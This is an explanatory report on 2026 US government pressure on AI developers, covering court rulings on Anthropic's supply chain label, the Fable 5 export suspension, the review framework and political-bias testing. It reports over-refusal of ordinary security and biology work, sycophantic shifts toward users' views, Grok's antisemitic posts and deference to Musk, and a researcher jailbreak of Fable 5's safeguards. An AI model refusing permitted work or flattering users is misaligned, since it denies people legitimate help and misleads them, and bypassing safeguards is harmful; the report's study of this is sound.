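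Her other points are stronger. The two limits had been in place for two years. In that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised Claude, and nobody raised a supply chain risk until the talks became public. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The measures also went far beyond replacing a supplier. The housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, and defence contractors could not do unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on contractors. The refusal probably set off the dispute, but anger at Anthropic's public stance best explains the scale of the penalty.

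Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, that the company did not meet the 2010-era law's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint.

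Retaliation law does little to help a developer that changes a model's answer after an official's remark, because the official then has no reason to punish the developer, and the developer has no penalty to challenge. But publicly punishing one company can make others more afraid of such remarks. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and employees of other AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology.

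### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic separately challenged the designation under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

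On September 25 the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use presented a national security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that he also found no constitutional violation, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

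AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* noted after the courts' first rulings that they disagreed partly because they were applying separate laws. Lin read the older law as aimed at covert sabotage, which is unlike an open argument about contract terms. The majority in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. Anthropic complains that this reading lets an official exclude a contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

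The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, which made the punishment look sweeping. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain. A military department can defend such an exclusion much more easily, even if its reasons for distrusting the supplier are poor.

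These differences don't fully reconcile the rulings, because both courts considered the First Amendment and the same officials' conduct over the same few days. The majority's deference is easiest to defend on the technical risk, since judges are not well placed to predict how an opaque model will behave. It is less convincing on motive, because Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time and on their lawyers' later concessions, which a judge can weigh without understanding AI.

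CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern applies to any developer that sells to the Pentagon. If a supplier's ability to shape its own model's values is enough to make it a supply chain risk, officials could make the same case against almost any AI company they distrust.

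As of late November 2026, both rulings stood. Lin's decision removed the government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit's left in place the designation that bars contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

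Congress might also settle part of the dispute. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill under consideration in July would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal review of the most capable models. The same day, it gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5 was safe to release only if its safeguards worked.

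Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite those safeguards and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon warned the government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Officials feared that users would soon get past Fable's protections and reach its more dangerous abilities. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

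On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, the company suspended both models for everyone. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic said at the time that the government had not given detailed written support for its position.

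Two weeks of negotiations followed. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In a letter to the company that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

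The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's findings revealed none of the model's distinctive abilities, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had matched those findings. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a group of leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument.

Anthropic still worked with the government on the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9 percent, which would mean far fewer failures.) The company did not say how many more harmless requests are blocked as a result. Before the change, security professionals had complained that Fable blocked ordinary defensive work.

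CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is true of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to be unavailable for almost three weeks. But CAISI's tests may have come too late to affect the original order, and its view of the safeguards did not determine what other officials thought of the risk.

After Fable returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions as well as coding tasks. Fable had restricted biology since its release, so these users may have only just noticed the old limits. There is no public evidence that the government asked for new limits on biology, and the change Anthropic announced concerned cybersecurity.

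### What Anthropic promised

On June 30 Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing, and provide its threat reports before publication.
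- It will create teams for joint research on "shared government priorities" and set aside computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

None of these commitments mentions opinions, but they cover much more than the fault Amazon found. A later administration could also interpret "shared government priorities" to include more than security.

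Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to score jailbreaks. It proposed measuring how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first measure. Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, which meant nobody could check the June 12 order against one.

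### Whether the suspension was proper security work

The case for the government rests partly on Anthropic's own statement that the model could do serious harm without strong safeguards. Within three days of the release, a major technology company had reported a way around those safeguards. Waiting for a full investigation might have been reckless, because officials could not immediately know how broadly the technique worked, and a dangerous ability is hard to take back once attackers have used it.

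The government also acted on a safeguard finding that others could test. It had a specific technique and examples of the model's output, and Anthropic and other experts could dispute their importance with evidence. Officials used an open legal order rather than a hint, and they lifted it 18 days later, after Anthropic had changed the safeguard and CAISI had tested it. They did not ask Claude to favour one side of any argument. A developer that relies on safeguards to justify releasing a powerful model should expect a forceful response when somebody bypasses one.

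The first argument against the order is that the technique seems to have added little. If weaker models could do the same work, removing Fable took little from attackers and deprived defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic then agreed to block more requests that it considered harmless. It wanted to close the gap and might have improved the classifier anyway, but its best public model was unavailable when it decided how much harmless work to block. Bove points out that the company was also preparing to go public and had reason to avoid open hostility with the administration. The fact that Anthropic called the new classifier an improvement is therefore weak evidence that it would have blocked the same requests without the order.

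Outsiders know about the bargain mainly from Anthropic's announcement and brief statements by Lutnick. They don't know which fixes officials rejected, whether Anthropic offered a narrower one, or what else came up in the talks. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and ensure "alignment across the US Government". He probably meant agreement among agencies rather than the model's values, although Bove paraphrased him as meaning alignment with US interests. The word "approve" is more worrying because it suggests that the department can clear models for release, a power the voluntary testing agreements do not give it.

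Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, said the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The Cato Institute objected more broadly that AI tools are speech and that export controls let a single official silence an entire model. That fairly describes the order, which silenced even Fable's harmless answers for almost three weeks. But the order did not favour any opinion, and the free-speech objection would be much stronger if officials had used the suspension to bargain over political answers.

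On the public evidence, the Commerce Department was right to investigate and probably entitled to demand a repair, but it has not justified removing the whole model. The secrecy matters more for later cases. Maryland's film exhibitors could at least challenge a rejection in court, whereas Anthropic's model was off the market, with no published standard for its return. There is no evidence that any official also asked for a different answer on immigration during those two weeks, but if one had, the announcement about the classifier might have been exactly the same.

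The two disputes also affected the public very differently. Hegseth's demand would have removed limits on the military's use of Claude, and nothing in the record suggests that he asked for changes to the public version. He did not get what he wanted, and a judge found that he had broken the law. The Commerce Department changed the public version and met far less legal resistance, and the change also hindered programmers with harmless requests.

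Anthropic's choices resemble those of the booksellers and steel companies of the 1950s and 1960s. It fought to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance because, in its own words, giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It gave way on some harmless coding requests, which mattered much less to it than getting Fable 5 back on sale.

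## The voluntary review framework and the testers' independence, May to December 2026

Before May 2026, CAISI had announced agreements with only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to test their new models. On May 5 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan.

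NIST described the work as national security testing and did not mention political opinions. Specialists from other agencies comment on the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, which also focuses on national security.

Some of CAISI's other work comes closer to assessing models' opinions. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes the part of the Action Plan that directed the centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. NIST's list of updates also records an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI models when the government buys them. The purchasing rules require ideological neutrality, so a developer may deal with the same small centre over both an unreleased model and a sale that depends on its model's opinions. Nothing in NIST's summary suggests that CAISI checks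 for neutrality in either role.

Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after officials had argued for weeks over how strict it should be. Much of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) concerns defending government computer networks, and only its third section deals with new models.

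That section first requires officials to develop a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know where the threshold lies, but it can ask whether a model it is still building will exceed that threshold.

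Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer, because the order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and public release, though some news reports described the period as 30 days before public release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

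A fixed period is one of the protections that Maryland's film exhibitors lacked. It is weaker here because Trump set no consequence for exceeding it. If officials ask for another two weeks, the developer has to either agree or risk annoying them.

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The arrangement also gives officials a say in who receives a valuable product first.

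The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These mainly protect the developer, whose trade secrets could leak. A requirement on use could also confine officials to security questions, but Trump left the content of that requirement to the framework.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Two of the order's general provisions limit this assurance. One preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers against Fable 5. The other prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. A company that officials forced to wait for approval could still invoke the Constitution or a statute, but it could not sue them for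 breaking the order.

The order does not mention political opinions, bias or neutrality. Trump had addressed those subjects in his 2025 order on "woke AI", so his officials could have written a similar requirement here. Complaints from an official about a model's answer on immigration would fall outside the benchmark's purpose, but Trump did not forbid officials to raise other matters while they had the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says participating companies may face "more probing questions" about training data, among other things. Such questions can concern security, since the data may teach a model to write attack code, but they can also lead quickly to a discussion of why the model leans to one side politically.

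### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. In late June, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to offer the model at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios's source attributed the request to the model's abilities, which were close to those of Anthropic's Mythos, and denied that the administration had become stricter in general.

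OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to making such a process "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It went along because it considered this "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This reason suggests that OpenAI did not feel free to release the model whenever it liked, and expected that refusing would delay the public release further.

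Lutnick also called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, two days before the preview. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, said he warned Altman not to release it publicly without prior approval. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. If the second account is accurate, Lutnick demanded the kind of preclearance that Trump had declined to authorise three weeks earlier.

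CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had approved a wide release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official was right about the order, but OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request and announced a public date only after more testing and meetings with officials.

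GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. In an interview that day, CNBC asked Altman whether the process had led OpenAI to make changes or add safeguards. "Yes, of course," he replied. He said that when testers found something, OpenAI would either agree that it was a problem and address it or explain that it was "a good behavior to have". Altman said the company had made "many changes", but Smillie (2026) noted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that he did not detail them. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that he also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

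Altman's account is good evidence that OpenAI could argue with the testers and sometimes keep a behaviour they had questioned. The changes were probably mostly to safeguards, since the interviewer had asked about those. Some may have made the model refuse less, because OpenAI had said it would use the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks. But "behavior" is a broad word, and without a list of the changes, outsiders can't check whether they all concerned security.

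### The framework that the White House kept private

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4 officials went through the finished framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Uninvited companies did not learn what it contained.

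The available description comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop*. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the 30 days, officials must keep a model in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review and encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they plan to release.

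CAISI has already scored Chinese models on their agreement with Communist Party talking points, which the government treats as a security concern. Because "national security risk" is not defined, an official could stretch the phrase to cover what an American model says about a war or an election. None of the people who described the framework said that anyone had proposed this.

Asking for nearly finished models makes sense for testing safeguards, because the safeguards on an early version may differ from those the public will get. It also makes political comments more likely, because an official may care a great deal about an answer that millions of people will read in three weeks. The logs would not reveal such a comment, since they record who opened the model, not what an official later told the company.

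The order requires secrecy for the cyber benchmark but not for the framework. A White House official said the absence of a classification did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone," which expresses a preference but gives no reason for it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

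There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A published threshold might help a developer keep a model just below it, and published test questions would soon lose their value. These reasons do not apply to the rules about which officials may attend a review, what subjects they may raise and what happens after 30 days. An outsider would need these rules to recognise a request that went beyond security.

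### How free companies are to decline

CAISI cannot block a release, order a change or fine a developer, but other government officials have considerable power over the companies whose models it tests. Most of those officials have used that power recently.

| Power | Who holds it | What officials have done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
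| Supply chain designation | Pentagon | Barred contractors from using Claude on defence contracts |
| Decisions to buy or drop a model | Every federal agency | Stopped using Claude in February 2026 on Trump's instruction, which a judge later overturned |
| Neutrality terms in contracts | Every federal agency | Had to add them to purchasing policies by March 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | The president and the agencies he authorises | Threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 |
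| A say in who gets a model first | White House offices | Limited the GPT-5.6 preview to approved partners |
| Criminal prosecution | Justice Department | Received an instruction in order 14409 to give priority to hacking with AI |

The government seems unlikely to use the last of these powers, because the hacking laws are aimed mainly at people who break into computers deliberately. But Forlini reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed in the summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems. A company in that position has another reason to stay on good terms with the government.

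CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also controls exports, so a developer can't easily treat the testers as a separate body with no influence over its business. Volokh described this difficulty with narrow disclaimers. The no-licence clause covers only one section of one order, but a developer has to consider everything in the table.

The order of events in June suggests that companies noticed the risk of refusing. Anthropic reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the export order followed. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI received a request and accepted it. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI's description was accurate, but when it accepted, it knew that its main rival had just lost two products.

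Developers may also have more innocent reasons to cooperate. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic suspended its models, according to Axios's source. OpenAI has also told policymakers that it wants the testers to have more money and support. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July. A developer may cooperate because a government specialist can find a flaw that its own staff missed, or because a shared review makes it easier to defend a release later. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a briefing from the law firm Taft, predicted that taking part might become normal in the industry.

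The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a leading developer that declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences. Most leading developers were in roughly that position with Britain's institute in the spring of 2024. After the American events of 2026, companies have much less reason to expect the same treatment, at least for models that are very good at hacking. Refusing remains legal, but the consequences of refusing are probably serious enough that a developer would rather give way on anything it considers minor. One answer about politics might well seem minor compared with the release date of a flagship model.

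### Whom the testers answer to

A strong and independent testing centre could reduce this pressure by keeping its technical findings separate from what politicians want. CAISI has had trouble doing so. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a minor role in the decisions to restrict Fable 5 and to delay GPT-5.6. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but presidential advisers who disagreed with one another made the decision, and the tests apparently had little influence on it.

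The centre has also lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he took the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Staff may have inferred from this what their superiors liked, much as the FDIC's regional director did with payday lending.

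On June 9 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put Trump's order into effect. Gizmodo summarised the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. On June 26 Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the two White House officials responsible for cyber and science policy, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the block and say whether CAISI would keep testing Chinese models for propaganda.

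By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That claim is too broad, because NIST's list of updates includes assessments of several Chinese models from July and August, one of them done with Britain's institute, and general guidance on testing and responding to incidents. But no summary on the list since the joint reports of 2024 describes a test of an unreleased American model.

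CAISI has also stopped publishing political scores for Chinese models. The summary in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, safeguards and resistance to jailbreaks, but includes no measure of opinions. CAISI had already omitted such a score from its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, before the pause, so the pause alone does not explain the change. It may have stopped running the test or kept the results private.

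Outsiders therefore learn about tests of American models mostly from the companies. The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card puts CAISI's evaluation under cyber capabilities, which fits the official scope. According to Transformer, the documents for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that British testers found and none that CAISI found. The British institute has several times CAISI's budget, so it may have found more. Or CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

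In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

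The Associated Press also reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but sent a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

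Coordination is a reasonable aim. If officials ignored CAISI's tests when they restricted Fable 5, they might make better decisions with the testers working nearby, and some people hope the move will bring the centre more money. But Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so under the new arrangement the people who measure a model's dangers would answer to the people who decide whether to ask for a delay. An informal reporting line also leaves less of a record than a formal one. If an adviser asks a tester to mention something to a company, no organisation chart will show that the adviser had the authority to ask.

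The critics quoted by the Associated Press worry mainly that the White House will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Pressure on companies over their models' opinions would be the opposite failure, but the testers are badly placed to refuse a political instruction of any kind, because no statute defines their duties and they may not publish.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and leading AI companies signed another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and as of November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors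 by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Private auditors could make informal pressure somewhat harder because, unlike the government, they can't withhold export licences. Much depends on the standards, which will come a month after the hiring deadline for the people who will presumably apply them. The commitments Reuters described concern safety and internal controls, not opinions.

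### Whether testers have asked for different opinions

No document or news report cited here shows a government tester asking an American developer to change a model's political opinions. Order 14409 and NIST's announcements limit the official work to security. Altman mentioned safeguards and "behavior" but no political topic. Budd and Khanna both complained about how the administration was treating the testers, but neither accused the testers of this. Such requests are possible, and officials outside the testing programme have publicly objected to models' opinions, but the claim that testers have done so privately is so far unsupported.

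The absence of reported requests is more reassuring if a request would probably have become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thought at the start of the year that there was a 20 percent chance of a tester making such a request. If nine in ten requests would have come out by December, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If only one in four would have come out, the estimate should fall only to about 16 percent. When reviewers and companies work under nondisclosure terms, the rules are private and nobody lists the changes, silence is roughly what one would expect whether or not a tester made a request.

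The lack of reports is stronger evidence against some kinds of request than others. Reporters learned of both Lutnick's call to Altman and the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 within a day. OpenAI publicly criticised the process while it was still waiting to release the model. If the government had demanded that a company rewrite its model's answers about the president, with the release date at stake, many people would have known about it at a company whose employees evidently talk to journalists. It is fairly unlikely that several such demands were made and stayed secret.

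A passing remark on a technical call might never leak, because the people involved might not think anything worth leaking had happened. Two or three people might hear it, and the company might change one answer in a month when it was changing hundreds of other things. The engineer who made the change might not know where the idea came from.

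## Measuring whether a model's opinions or refusals have moved

An official's remark matters only if it changes the model's answers. Even if nobody recorded the remark, anyone can question the released model and count its refusals. Ideally, a researcher would put the same questions to the version that government testers examined and the version released to the public. But outsiders almost never have access to the tested version, and if it had reduced safeguards, the comparison would prove little.

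Researchers compare one public release with the next, or question the same chatbot week after week. Neither method isolates a change made between safety testing and release, because the first public version already contains that change, along with everything else the developer changed.

### Paired and slanted prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test in which a tester asks a model to argue for one side of a dispute and, separately, for the other. The test has 1,350 such pairs of requests on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. A grader judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing arguments, and whether the model refused.

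In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. The ranking is uncertain because Anthropic ran some models with their system prompts and others without. But Anthropic published the questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can use them to test successive versions of one model under the same settings.

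OpenAI varies the slant of the question instead. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), its staff wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (severe bias), GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones did.

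OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions, so it is a poor measure of bias in the model's answers to those questions.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored framing and helpfulness separately, because a model can look fair by being equally unhelpful to everybody. When asked, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity, but it declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms. Scores depend heavily on what the testers count as bias. No leading model scored above 48 percent for consistent framing in this study, although earlier models from some of the same companies had scored above 90 percent on Anthropic's test.

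Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model to treat the two sides alike, using roughly 500 prompts for each measure. Its framing score rose from 21 to 62 percent and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 percent. If larger models respond similarly, a developer could substantially change a model's political behaviour between a government test and release without building a new model.

### Who grades the answers

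AI models do most of the grading, because people can't read thousands of essays after every update. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Anthropic's main results. It agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair of responses was even-handed 92 percent of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. The AI graders are more consistent, but they may also miss the same problems.

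Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains where the graders differed. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair down. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking as its grader and checked it against reference answers OpenAI had created, but its report gives no agreement rate.

The choice of grader can affect the result more than a real change in the model. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of Anthropic's procedure to 11 models in 16 languages. Three AI graders read the same pairs, and the share they judged even-handed ranged from 86 to 97 percent. The graders agreed on which topics scored worst (gender, immigration and climate change) and on which side the models favoured. Because the graders' overall estimates differed, anyone tracking a model over time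 should save its answers and have one grader mark the old and new ones together.

Researchers define refusals differently. Anthropic counted a refusal when a model declined to help, and found rates of 3 and 5 percent for its two models. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, also counted answers that set out both sides without taking one, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 92 percent of the time when users pressed it on abortion. The tasks and models also differed, so a reader who compared these rates directly might wrongly conclude that Claude had become far more cautious.

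### Answers that depend on the user

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the user first revealed a randomly assigned opinion, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the results and agreed 94 percent of the time. A human coder also graded a sample of 700 on the same eleven-point scale, and 78 percent of the coder's scores were within one point of theirs.

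On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted towards each user's view. Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users but in 5 percent or fewer to any other group. An average that treated refusals as moderate answers would have made Claude and Gemma look alike.

Testers can influence their own results in the same way. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires, changing only what the person asking said about themselves. They concluded that such audits partly measure how a model accommodates whoever it infers is asking. Refusals also vary with the user. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), researchers gave models short biographies of imaginary users, and one small Llama model's refusal rate differed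 by 17 percentage points between racial groups. A tester who rewrites a prompt's introduction between testing two versions of a model could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the model.

The language of the prompt also affects the political views a model expresses. Amayuelas and colleagues had models write about political topics under neutral instructions, then measured where each passage fell between arguments the same model had written for and against the topic. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did, so an English-only test could easily miss a change that affects Spanish speakers.

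### Changes that outsiders noticed

Outsiders could follow Grok's changes in 2025 in unusual detail because xAI had begun publishing its system prompts after the "white genocide" episode in May. In early July the company told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Fortune reported that Lucas Hansen, a programmer at the nonprofit CivAI, linked the new prompt to an apparent shift to the right.

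Grok's antisemitic posts followed within days (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI blamed an update made late on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder reported that the update had brought back an outdated instruction, which led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X. Willison could not find that instruction in the published prompts, so outsiders could not confirm the cause even with a public prompt history.

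Soon afterwards, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, though its official prompt did not tell it to. According to The Decoder, Willison's best explanation was that the model "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. A model can apparently defer to a powerful person even if nobody has asked it to.

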